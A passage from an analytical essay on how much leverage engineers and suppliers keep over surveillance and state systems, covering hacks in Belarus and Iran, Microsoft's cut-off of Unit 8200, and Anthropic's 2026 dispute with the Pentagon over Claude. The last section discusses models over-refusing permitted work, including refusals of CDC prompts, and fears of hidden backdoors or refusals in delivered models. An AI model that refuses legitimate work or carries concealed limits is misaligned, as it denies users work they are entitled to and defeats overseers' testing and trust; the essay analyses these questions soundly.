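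Chef objected that Vargo had acted alone, broken the community's procedures and stopped the work of customers who had nothing to do with ICE. The last objection is serious but not decisive, since most strikes also inconvenience strangers. Vargo had asked for an answer before he acted, and his action was reversible. In the notice he left in place of his code, he apologized for the disruption and offered to restore everything if Chef cancelled the contract.

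Overwriting strangers' files is much harder to defend. The Open Source Initiative's *Open source ‘protestware’ harms Open Source* supports protest as free speech and accepts harmless messages, but condemns the node-ipc attack as indiscriminate. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, but not its owner's politics. A Russian dissident, or a Ukrainian sympathizer using a Russian connection to hide, could lose the same files as a soldier.

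The organization suggests that maintainers put uncensored news in the public notes that accompany changes to code. A government can ignore such notes, but the node-ipc attack didn't give the Russian government much to worry about either. The known complaints about the attack came from a student and a supposed human rights worker.

*Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware* (2023) adds that a maintainer's choice affects people with very different degrees of involvement, including other members of the open-source community. Even a failed attack harms them if it makes users afraid of updates, because those users will be slower to install patches from maintainers who have never protested. Users with no engineers to check the code will have the most trouble telling which updates are safe.

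## Hackers against police and prison systems in Belarus and Iran

An owner who stops installing updates, whether from fear of protesters or for lack of engineers, keeps every security hole the updates would have closed. As people discover more holes, an unpatched surveillance or policing system becomes easier to break into each year, until an enemy takes it over. This suggests that engineers' consent still matters after deployment, because a government with determined enemies would always need engineers.

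In Belarus and Iran, hackers broke into police, prison and surveillance systems. These cases show what an owner loses when attackers get in, and engineers gain leverage only if that loss is more than the owner will tolerate. Both governments still had engineers, so the cases don't show how quickly an abandoned system would fall to attackers.

### The Belarusian police databases

In August 2020 President Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in an election that the United States and other countries called fraudulent, and police violently put down the protests that followed. The next month anonymous technology workers formed the Cyber Partisans, the group that later claimed responsibility for the attack on Aeroflot. Early on they broke into the police list of wanted people and added Lukashenko's name, according to Bloomberg. By August 2021 the group had about 15 members, but only three or four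 did the hacking.

That summer the hackers copied much of the interior ministry's data. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes a passport database with every citizen's photograph, address and workplace, and a restricted section on secret service staff. The hackers also took traffic police records and ten years of emergency calls, including calls from people informing on their neighbours. A spokesman for the hackers told Bloomberg that they had one to two million minutes of phone calls that the ministry had secretly recorded. In *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime*, Nerusch (2021) reports a claim of hundreds of thousands of hours. Two million minutes is about 33,000 hours, so at least one of these claims is badly wrong.

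Outsiders verified some of the stolen data. The German broadcaster DW, for which Nerusch was writing, submitted the name of a Belarusian colleague and within minutes received the colleague's passport photos and address, including a typing error that was also in the passport. Journalists also verified the traffic records, but not the emergency calls, according to Belsat. The ministry had not confirmed the break-in by mid-August, The Moscow Times reported. Lukashenko came close to confirming it when he told ministers who couldn't protect their computers to "write things by hand and put them in drawers".

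Much less stopped working, though from 8 to 16 July people could not use many of the ministry's services, including car registration and the payment of fines. The ministry blamed a heatwave. CEPA calls this untrue, but gives no direct evidence that the hackers caused the failure. The group also claimed to have sabotaged more than 240 surveillance cameras and suspended over 125,000 fines, but neither claim has independent support.

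One of the files listed nearly 39,000 people, mostly protesters. Copying it gave the opposition evidence of repression, but the police still had the original.

Software patches might not have kept the hackers out. According to their spokesman, an associate got inside a government building and broke into the network from there. A member told DW that people at the ministries often used the same password. Engineers can help with both problems, but so can guards who control entry and managers who enforce password rules.

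### The attack on the railway

The Cyber Partisans moved from copying files to disabling computers in January 2022, when Russian troops were arriving in Belarus before the invasion of Ukraine. They had entered the state railway's network in December, according to SecurityWeek. In late January they encrypted files that the railway needed, and offered to hand over the decryption key if the Russian troops left and the government freed certain political prisoners.

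The railway called the intrusion minor and admitted only to slower electronic ticketing, RFE/RL (2022) reported. In *Belarus's New Revolutionaries*, Gallagher (2022) reports that railway employees described trains stopping in several cities. The effect on ticket sales is easier to establish. Online sales for numbered seats returned after two days, but passengers still couldn't buy unnumbered tickets, according to the opposition site Charter 97's *Belarusian Railway Has Not Still Recovered from the Blow by ‘Cyber Partisans’*. In March the railway was still restoring its systems and said it would open 50 extra ticket offices. By July a former employee estimated that the railway had repaired 90% of the systems.

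Three days into the invasion, Fortune (2022) reported the group's claim that another attack had forced the railway to control its trains manually. Bloomberg's reporters could not verify the claim. The former employee told Gallagher that Russian military transport in Belarus was in disorder for a week in March, but he attributed this to physical sabotage as well as hacking, and nobody can separate their effects.

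The Russian troops stayed and the prisoners were not released, but the attack on the railway did more lasting damage than the one on the ministry. It could have been much worse. The hackers said they had reached the signalling system but left it alone for safety reasons. If so, the railway escaped worse damage because they chose to hold back, and a foreign army might not.

The railway could also fall back on its staff, who could sell paper tickets and direct trains by hand. A successful attack on an automated system can therefore give some leverage back to the workers the system replaced, since any of them could refuse to do the work.

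### What the stolen files did to the police

Gallagher reports that ByPol, a group of former Belarusian police officers who work with the hackers, used 10 million stolen passport and licence photographs to build its own face-recognition system. ByPol used it to identify suspected spies and officers who had attacked protesters. In 2024 the Cyber Partisans published personal files on more than 8,600 secret police agents and released a tool for identifying them from photographs, according to Euromaidan Press (2025).

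Leaking officers' and informers' personal details could hurt a government more than a week without car registration. An officer who expects strangers to learn his name and address may hesitate to beat someone, and an informer may stop calling. An adviser to the exiled opposition leader told Bloomberg that the leaks had made officials distrust each other. His position gave him a motive to believe this, and there is no count of officers who resigned or informers who stopped calling.

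Some accounts also inflate the number of people exposed. *In the digital shadows, Belarusian cyber partisans unnerve Lukashenka* (Kirichenko, 2025) quotes an analyst who says the group exposed over 40,000 informants of the KGB, Belarus's security service. But the group's spokeswoman, Yuliana Shemetovets, describes 40,000 messages that people sent through the KGB's website over nine years, and says the leak affected dozens of recruited agents.

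Shemetovets also says that the government lacks skilled security staff and struggles to obtain the technology it needs. She is hardly neutral, but if she is right, Belarus is a fairly close test of the claim that a police state needs good security engineers. It has had too few of them and hackers have repeatedly broken in, but CEPA called the group "a thorn, not a mortal threat", and Lukashenko is still in power.

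### Footage from Evin prison

In August 2021 a group calling itself Edalat-e Ali (Ali's Justice) began releasing security camera footage from Evin, a Tehran prison known for the abuse of inmates. One clip showed a guard beating a prisoner. Officials spent days denying what the footage showed and claimed that Israel had hired actors, according to DW's *Videos confirm systemic abuse in Iran's jails* (2021). On 24 August the head of Iran's prisons accepted responsibility for the "unacceptable behaviours", as Amnesty International's *Iran* (2021) reports.

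That admission makes the Evin footage better confirmed than most of the Belarusian material, but the footage covers only part of the prison. Former inmates said it showed the public wards and not the intelligence section, according to RFE/RL.

The hackers also released a video of the prison's control room as they blocked its computers. They said this had happened months earlier, and the government had not disclosed it, according to The Record's *Hacktivists leak videos of abuse in Iran Evin prison*. It isn't publicly known how long the computers were out of use. The guards still had walls, locks and keys, and there is no sign that the prison had to release anyone. State television soon announced that the authorities had brought the culprits to justice. Evin was still operating as a prison when Israel bombed it in 2025.

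### Who was watching through Tehran's cameras

A later intrusion in Iran seems to have been far more dangerous to the country's leaders. Kang and Mednick (2026) report in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, an Associated Press investigation, that the government installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest. Cameras in the subway use face recognition to identify women who aren't wearing headscarves.

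On 28 February 2026 an air strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Two unnamed people, an intelligence official and someone briefed on the operation, told Kang and Mednick that Israel had used hacked street cameras to help track him. The second said that almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras had been compromised for years. According to The JC, the Financial Times had already published a similar account from two sources. In NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), an unnamed Israeli defence official said that hacked traffic cameras had located Khamenei, but NPR had not confirmed the Financial Times's wider account.

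Those three reports could come from five people or as few as two, since all the sources are anonymous. Israeli officials may also want Iran's surviving leaders to believe that Israel sees everything.

Some Iranian politicians had made similar claims before the strike. In September 2025 the lawmaker Mahmoud Nabavian said that Israel controlled "all the city cameras at our intersections" and had used them to find a meeting of Iran's security council that it bombed that June. Iran International's *Tehran city official confirms traffic-camera images were used by Israel* (2025) overstates its evidence in its headline. The councillor it quotes said that information might have gone abroad, and did not name Israel.

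Israel probably watched through at least some of the cameras, because people on both sides say so. The claim that it had nearly all of them is much less certain. Israel also had other sources of information. The CIA had human intelligence on Khamenei, according to Berman in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*.

The cameras presumably kept working for Iran's police throughout, because a spy who wants to watch a street needs the camera to stay on. This kind of intrusion therefore doesn't shorten the system's unattended life, as I have defined it. The police could have kept finding women without headscarves while Israel planned to kill the people who gave the police orders. A ruler who understood this would care a great deal about security work, yet Iran apparently left the cameras exposed for months after Nabavian's public warning.

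It is less clear whether better maintenance would have kept Israel out. Sanctions make it hard for Iran to get current hardware and software, and pirated copies of Windows are common there. In that respect, Iran resembles an owner whose suppliers have stopped work. But Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* points out that an intelligence service can buy the same equipment and look for security holes that nobody else knows about. Maintenance wouldn't close those holes, because the manufacturer can't patch a hole it hasn't discovered.

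Isolation helps more against ordinary hackers. A researcher told the magazine that the hard part is getting into a closed government network, and that once inside, a hacker may not need passwords for the cameras. But one disloyal insider can open such a network. An air gap probably protects the US nuclear-message system, which has few users, all known, better than it could protect tens of thousands of cameras across a city.

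### Eighty thousand cameras without a patch

Most camera owners don't have Israel as an enemy, and many leave well-known security faults unpatched. In September 2021 the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision released a fix for a fault that let outsiders take over its cameras. The fault was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, the same as the destructive versions of node-ipc. Criminals were hijacking unpatched cameras by December, according to ThreatDown's *Thousands of Hikvision video cameras remain unpatched and vulnerable to takeover*.

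In July 2022 the security company CYFIRMA examined about 285,000 Hikvision devices reachable over the internet. About 80,000 of them, or 28%, still had the fault. They belonged to 2,300 organizations in 100 countries, according to CYFIRMA's *News Coverage from Bleeping Computer* (2022).

If all 285,000 devices had the fault when the fix came out, and owners repaired them at a steady rate for ten months, then

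(80,000 / 285,000)^(1/10) ≈ 0.88,

so owners fixed about 12% of the remaining devices each month. The true rate was probably lower, because some of the devices may never have had the fault.

A 2026 scan that Kang and Mednick cite found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds worldwide, including almost 2,000 in Iran. It covered cameras in general, so it doesn't show how many Hikvision owners have installed the fix since 2022.

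Hikvision's engineers had already written the patch, but the owners of those 80,000 devices weren't using it, so they would have been no worse off if the engineers had refused to write it. The owners needed somebody to install it, which takes less skill than writing it. Many of them probably didn't know about the fault, and others may have decided that a camera which still showed the car park was good enough. Either way, an engineer can't gain much by withholding a repair from an owner who doesn't see the need for it.

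### How AI changes the race to patch

AI systems became much better at finding security holes in 2026, which makes neglecting a system's security riskier. Shemetovets said in June that the Cyber Partisans' membership had stayed stable over the past year because AI had become an important tool for expanding their work, according to UNIAN's summary of a Forbes article. AI also makes stolen video more useful, since software can now search footage in real time, a job that once took teams of analysts weeks or months.

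An invented example gives a sense of the effect. Suppose that people discover *h* serious holes a year in a surveillance system, and that each hole left open carries a yearly risk *q* that an enemy uses it. If nobody installs patches, *ht* holes are open after *t* years, and the risk of a break-in keeps rising. The chance of getting that far without one is

exp(−*hqt*² / 2).

An unpatched system that gains two security holes a year, each with a 10% yearly risk of a break-in, has an even chance of being broken into within about 2.6 years. If AI doubles both numbers, that falls to 1.3 years. An owner who installs every patch after a fixed delay has only a few holes open at any time, so the risk stays level.

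| How soon the owner closes each hole | Even chance of a break-in within: before AI | After AI doubles both numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| After a month | 42 years | 10 years |
| After a week | 180 years | 45 years |

The longer times are unrealistic, because patches don't stop stolen passwords, disloyal insiders or security holes that only an intelligence service knows about. Comparing the rows is more useful. If AI also helps an owner cut its delay from a month to a week, it ends up slightly safer than before. An owner with nobody to install patches gets none of this help and loses half its time.

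The owner of a hacked system can manage without its engineers unless the damage is serious, and most of the intrusions in Belarus and Iran left the police able to work. Future attacks may do more damage, because the Cyber Partisans say they plan more destructive operations against Russia. In November 2026 they and Silent Crow claimed to have wiped servers at Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, after about six months inside its network. Rosstat confirmed an attack but said it had found no evidence that its databases were compromised, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers*.

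If hackers start wiping police databases as readily as they have copied them, governments will need security work much more urgently, but they may not need many willing engineers to do it. A police force with an AI system that finds security flaws and writes patches might need only a few loyal technicians to test and install the patches. The programmers who built the database could then refuse to help without putting it at much greater risk.

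## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: what a cloud host can stop

A few loyal technicians are enough to keep a policing system running only if the police own the computers. When a state rents storage and computing from a cloud company, that company's staff keep the machines running, and the company can suspend an account, a storage service or an AI service at any time. A hosted system can run unattended only until the host disconnects it, as Microsoft's Russian cloud customers found in 2024. How soon it runs again then depends on how fast its owner can move it to other computers.

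In September 2025 Microsoft used this power against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that does roughly what the National Security Agency does in the United States.

### A million calls an hour

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partners published an investigation into the unit's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's version, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area within Azure. Until then the unit could store the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. With Azure it began to store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and staff described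 the project's ambition as "a million calls an hour".

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. One officer said that when the army wants to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive is where "they find the excuse".

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied working with Microsoft on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft's own review later found.

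Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, according to the leaked documents, but it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian later estimated that the call archive alone held up to 8,000 terabytes, in a follow-up reprinted by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

### Seven weeks in 2025

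In May, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it sold cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry, but said it had found no evidence in a first review that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza. On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's report, the company opened a second review under an outside law firm, Covington & Burling.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff on 25 September that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services.

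Most of the business continued. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, and the ministry kept its Windows and Office licences. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the staff campaign No Azure for Apartheid called the decision unprecedented but complained that it covered "only one unit of the Israeli military".

### Eight days to move the archive

The recordings were gone by the time Microsoft acted. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, later gave Ireland's data protection regulator internal screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the group alleges that the transfer to Israel began on 7 August, the day after the Guardian's report. It says Microsoft enabled the transfer by raising the ministry's storage quotas,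 which limit how much data can move in or out at once, and that the transfer finished before the second review opened.

These are allegations, but Microsoft does not dispute that the customer moved its data in August. It says the customer chose to move it and that the data went to another provider. The Guardian's intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, and Amazon did not comment.

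If the unit moved 8,000 terabytes in eight days, the average rate was

(8,000 × 10¹² × 8 bits) / (8 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 93 gigabits per second,

about as much as 93 very fast home connections running flat out day and night. It is easy to see why the quotas mattered.

Eight days is therefore a plausible estimate of how long it took to rescue the data. To replace the system, the unit would also have needed to set up elsewhere the services it had used on Azure to transcribe and translate calls. It isn't publicly known when officers could search the archive again. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that unnamed military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had backed up its data and that the cut-off did no damage to operations. The officials would have had reason to say this even if it were false. Still, a long gap in service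 seems unlikely to me, because the unit had built the first version of the system and had seven weeks between the newspaper report and Microsoft's announcement.

If Microsoft had cut the unit off suddenly on 6 August, the unit might have lost whatever data it had not copied. A host's leverage depends a good deal on surprise. But a company that locks customers out of their data without notice will frighten its other customers, including those with nothing to hide. Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reported that Microsoft had probably given some warning, but could not confirm it.

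### What an engineer could have stopped

Microsoft's executives decide whether to disconnect a customer. Its engineers run the data centres but don't choose the customers, and there is no report of an engineer trying to cut off Unit 8200 without permission.

Microsoft's engineers could have refused to build the system. By early 2022 they were in daily contact with Unit 8200, and IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* repeats the Guardian's estimate that Microsoft gave Israeli intelligence units 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war. At 2,000 hours a year, that is the work of nine or ten people for one year. Microsoft employs thousands of engineers in Israel alone, and some of those on the project had served in Unit 8200, so a manager could easily have replaced an engineer who refused.

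The storage quotas look more promising. Suppose the engineer responsible had refused to raise them, nobody else had stepped in, and the lower limit had slowed the transfer to a tenth of its speed. Moving the whole archive would have taken 80 days. When Microsoft announced the cut-off on 25 September, 49 days after the transfer began, the unit would have moved about 61% of the archive, leaving roughly 3,100 terabytes on Microsoft's servers. The tenth is an invented figure, somebody else probably would have stepped in, and the unit could have moved its most useful recordings first. But this is one of the few moments in the case when one person could have had a lasting effect by delaying the transfer for a few weeks.

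The engineer would also have had to know what the request was for, because a film studio moving its archive would need a higher quota too. After 6 August, an engineer who recognized the account and had read the Guardian could have guessed the purpose.

Insiders got results by disclosing what they knew. The leaked documents made the Guardian's report possible, and the report led to the cut-off. Unfortunately, Unit 8200 also learned from the report that it was time to move its data. A confidential warning to headquarters might have let Microsoft freeze the data first, but it might equally have led to no action, since the company had interviewed dozens of employees in its first review and found nothing wrong.

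### Protest, press or law

Staff had been protesting for months before the decision. At Microsoft's annual conference in May 2025, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech to accuse the company of killing Palestinians. In July, 60 investors asked for a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse its AI, but their $80 million in shares was a tiny holding in a company with annual revenue of $281.7 billion. In August, protesters occupied Smith's office, and the company fired two of them, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*.

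The order of events suggests that the press mattered most. An Associated Press investigation early in 2025 and the first months of protest led to a review that cleared the company. The August report, which cited documents and named a location where the data was stored, led to a new review in nine days and a cut-off in seven weeks. Smith thanked the Guardian for the report. But Microsoft might have answered it with another denial if its own staff had not been protesting inside its president's office.

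The role of legal risk is harder to assess. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of annual turnover, or about $11 billion for Microsoft. In 2023 the company had expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, so even a small chance of the maximum fine would outweigh that revenue. But the Irish complaint came in December 2025, more than two months after the cut-off, and the regulator had only begun to assess it at that point. Fear of such a case could have influenced Microsoft earlier, though Smith mentioned only the terms of service and the company's principles in his message to staff.

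In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders to "prevent or restrict services" to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. When Microsoft did restrict services, it acted under its own usage policy, and no court was involved.

### What a host can see

Microsoft stores its customers' files but promises not to look at them. During the second review, the company and its lawyers studied Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, contracts, emails and chat messages, and did not open anything the ministry had stored. Such records can show that a customer has used thousands of terabytes of storage in the Netherlands and paid for translation, but not whether the files are intercepted calls or recordings of training exercises.

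The promise is well justified, because a company that read everything on its servers to check for mass surveillance would itself be conducting it, including on the hospitals, newspapers and trade unions that keep files in the same data centres. But the promise also means that the host depends on other people to tell it what its machines are doing. Smith said that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

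Some Microsoft staff knew what kind of data Unit 8200 was storing, or could have worked it out. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" when a spy agency runs out of room for audio files. According to IHRB, some engineers knew that the data included raw intelligence, and the first review missed this partly because the best-informed people said the least.

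Loyalty may explain some of the silence. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the inquiry examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between their duties to the company and their support for the army after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Several had served in Unit 8200 or were still its reservists. Engineers' knowledge does little to check a state if the engineers who have it approve of what the state is doing.

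Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May 2026 after an investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several other managers also left. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), citing Globes, reports that Microsoft temporarily put its French subsidiary in charge.

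In June Microsoft declared the inquiry finished. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the findings had not changed since September and leaves out the departures. Microsoft promises stricter checks before national security contracts, periodic reviews of how customers' projects change, and closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through Trusted Technology Review. If Microsoft acts on the reports quickly, this could help with leaks that warn the customer. None of these measures lets Microsoft see what a customer has stored.

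Protests continued. In July 2026 a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and told colleagues that they had "the power and the responsibility" because they build Microsoft's technology, the Israeli news site Ynet reported. Microsoft's employees do have some power, but by then the unit's recordings had been stored outside Microsoft for most of a year.

### Contracts, local data centres and isolated clouds

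Israel already had a cloud arrangement designed to resist this sort of pressure. Under Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The Decoder reports that the two companies committed to building data centres in Israel to keep government and security data out of foreign regulators' reach. A Dutch court can't seize a disk in Israel. Microsoft, which had bid for Nimbus and lost, had no dedicated contract of this kind and kept much of the military's data in Europe.

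The location of the servers does not by itself stop a supplier from withdrawing service. Israeli finance ministry officials said in 2021 that the Nimbus terms also forbid Google and Amazon from shutting off services because of boycott pressure. Either company could still disconnect the customer, but it would risk damages, and an Israeli court could order its local staff to keep the servers running. Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 by enforcing its usual terms of service, but protesting engineers at Google or Amazon may have to persuade their employer to break a contract, which is a serious obstacle.

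EFF, a digital rights group, argued in 2026 that Google and Amazon should follow Microsoft's example and that neither had been as responsive. The two companies' contracts may partly explain this, although neither has shown much sign of wanting to leave.

The Microsoft case has pushed more of Israel's work to Amazon and Google. By May 2026 the defence ministry's computing units had moved large parts of their cloud systems to the two companies, according to The Decoder. The ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year on a smaller scale, mostly for simple products such as desktop software. Because it refused, Microsoft now has much less leverage if it wants to refuse again.

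A state can also buy its own servers. One source told +972 Magazine that doing so would have been significantly cheaper than using Azure, while others said the military didn't have the room. The lower price is easy to believe for storage alone. At 20 terabytes a drive, 8,000 terabytes fit on 400 drives, or 1,200 with two spare copies. The unit hoped to have ten times as much data within a few years, which would take 12,000 drives with the spare copies, still manageable for an army. Processors to transcribe millions of calls a day would cost more, and the army would need people to run them. Convenience and Sariel's enthusiasm seem to have mattered at least as much as necessity in the choice of Azure.

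Berger expects that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. Unit 8200 apparently moved to another company instead, perhaps because that was quicker. Having two or three large suppliers gives a state much of the protection of owning the hardware, as long as the suppliers don't all refuse at once.

An isolated cloud lets a state run a large company's software without the company controlling it. Such a cloud depends on the kind of separation that nine Google engineers refused to build in 2018. The company can no longer disconnect the state, and it loses the limited view it had of the state's use. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, so it would lack even the storage totals that helped its second review. It could still withhold patches and new versions, but the archive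 would keep storing new calls in the meantime.

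## Claude in the Pentagon's classified networks, 2024 to 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. The military was already running the model on classified networks that Anthropic couldn't access. Anthropic sued in two courts. Both cases depended partly on what the company could still do to the model after handing it over, so the judges received unusually detailed evidence on that question.

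### From first use to the removal order

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that Anthropic supplied through other companies' platforms. Four months later the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* of 27 August 2026.

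The usage policy for military work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but the surveillance limit did not cover foreigners.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers didn't have AI in mind when they wrote existing surveillance law. For example, millions of records that an agency lawfully holds may reveal little if nobody has time to read them, but a model could read them all and write a profile of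 each person.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential. On 26 February Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted.

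At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally designated the company under two different laws. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

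The two sides were still negotiating while this happened. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, emailed Amodei that they were "very close". In the email, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Michael asked for one more change to a clause on surveillance, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". Arguably, the original wording requires a law that allows the surveillance, while Michael's requires only that no law forbids it.

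### What Anthropic controlled after deployment

A supplier can use training, live filters, a usage policy and its choice of new versions to limit what a customer does with a model. The table shows what happened to each once the Pentagon had Claude Gov, according to the undisputed facts in Lin's order.

| Control | How it works | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers train the model to refuse some requests | Refusals stay in the model, and Anthropic can't change them |
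| Live filters | Separate software checks requests as they arrive | The filter records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and blocks nothing |
| Usage policy | The customer promises not to use the model in certain ways | The promise still applies, but Anthropic can't see whether the customer keeps it |
| New versions | Anthropic trains another model to replace the old one | Anthropic can withhold the new model, but the old one keeps running |

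Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The two limits at the centre of the dispute therefore depended on the Pentagon obeying them. If it didn't, Anthropic would have to find out before it could sue or end the contract, and it couldn't delete the model.

One incident shows how little Anthropic could see of the military's use of Claude. An Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic submitted media reports to the court that identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use. But Michael cited the executive's question as evidence of a "hostile posture", so even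 asking how a customer uses a model can harm a supplier.

### A refusal that engineers build in

Training is the only one of these controls that can stop a Claude Gov user in the middle of a task. Engineers decide what the model should refuse when they build it, and it can then refuse those requests on an isolated network long after the engineers have moved to other jobs. Trained-in refusals are an exception to the pessimistic argument that a programmer consents once and the program then obeys forever, because the engineers also have to object only once.

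But refusals trained into Claude are too crude to enforce Anthropic's two limits exactly. Suppose an analyst gives Claude 500 aerial photographs and asks it to mark the armed vehicles. The policy allows this if an officer checks every mark before anyone fires, but forbids it if a drone attacks whatever Claude marks. Claude receives the same photographs and request in both cases. A list of names raises a similar problem, because Claude may not be able to tell which people on it are American.

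Engineers could train the model to refuse anything that looks suspicious, but it would then refuse a lot of permitted work. Suppose the military makes 100,000 requests, and 100 of them break the policy. If the model refuses 90% of those 100 and 1% of the rest, it turns down 90 forbidden requests and 999 permitted ones, so about 92% of its refusals are mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the share of mistaken refusals will be high whenever forbidden requests are rare.

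In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Claude Gov exists partly to avoid such refusals. An owner who can fine-tune a model might also be able to remove refusals without the supplier's help, as users of open-weight models can.

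### Who tests and installs new versions

Michael set out the Pentagon's original reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum he wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also thought the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and might contain hidden biases or "backdoors" (secret ways in).

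Lin found nothing in the administrative record (the documents on which the government said it had based its decision) to explain how Anthropic could do any of this to a model already in use. Once Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users type. The model doesn't change by itself either, though an old Claude could become less useful as the world changes, which is called concept drift.

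Engineers update Claude by training a new model to replace the old one, because they can't patch a model as they would ordinary software. Before the military uses a new version, the cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate it independently. Evaluators give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's answers and set baselines. Anthropic answers questions and requests from the Pentagon, but doesn't run or supervise the evaluation. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own declarations, which the government had good reason to contest but didn't.

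The government changed its argument, now saying it feared that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future model before handing it over, and that the Pentagon's tests wouldn't find them. In a brief quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, Anthropic's lawyers called the change a retreat from a "demonstrably false premise".

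The new argument is more plausible than the old one. If a hidden refusal affects one prompt in 10,000, then 10,000 random test prompts have a

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

chance of exposing it, and 30,000 have a 95% chance. But if the refusal appears only in a kind of operation that the testers never thought to imitate, no number of such tests will find it. This is equally true of other companies' models, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. What remained was its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

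### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon has a serious argument even if Anthropic isn't a saboteur, which is that elected governments answer to voters for the wars they fight and software companies don't. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

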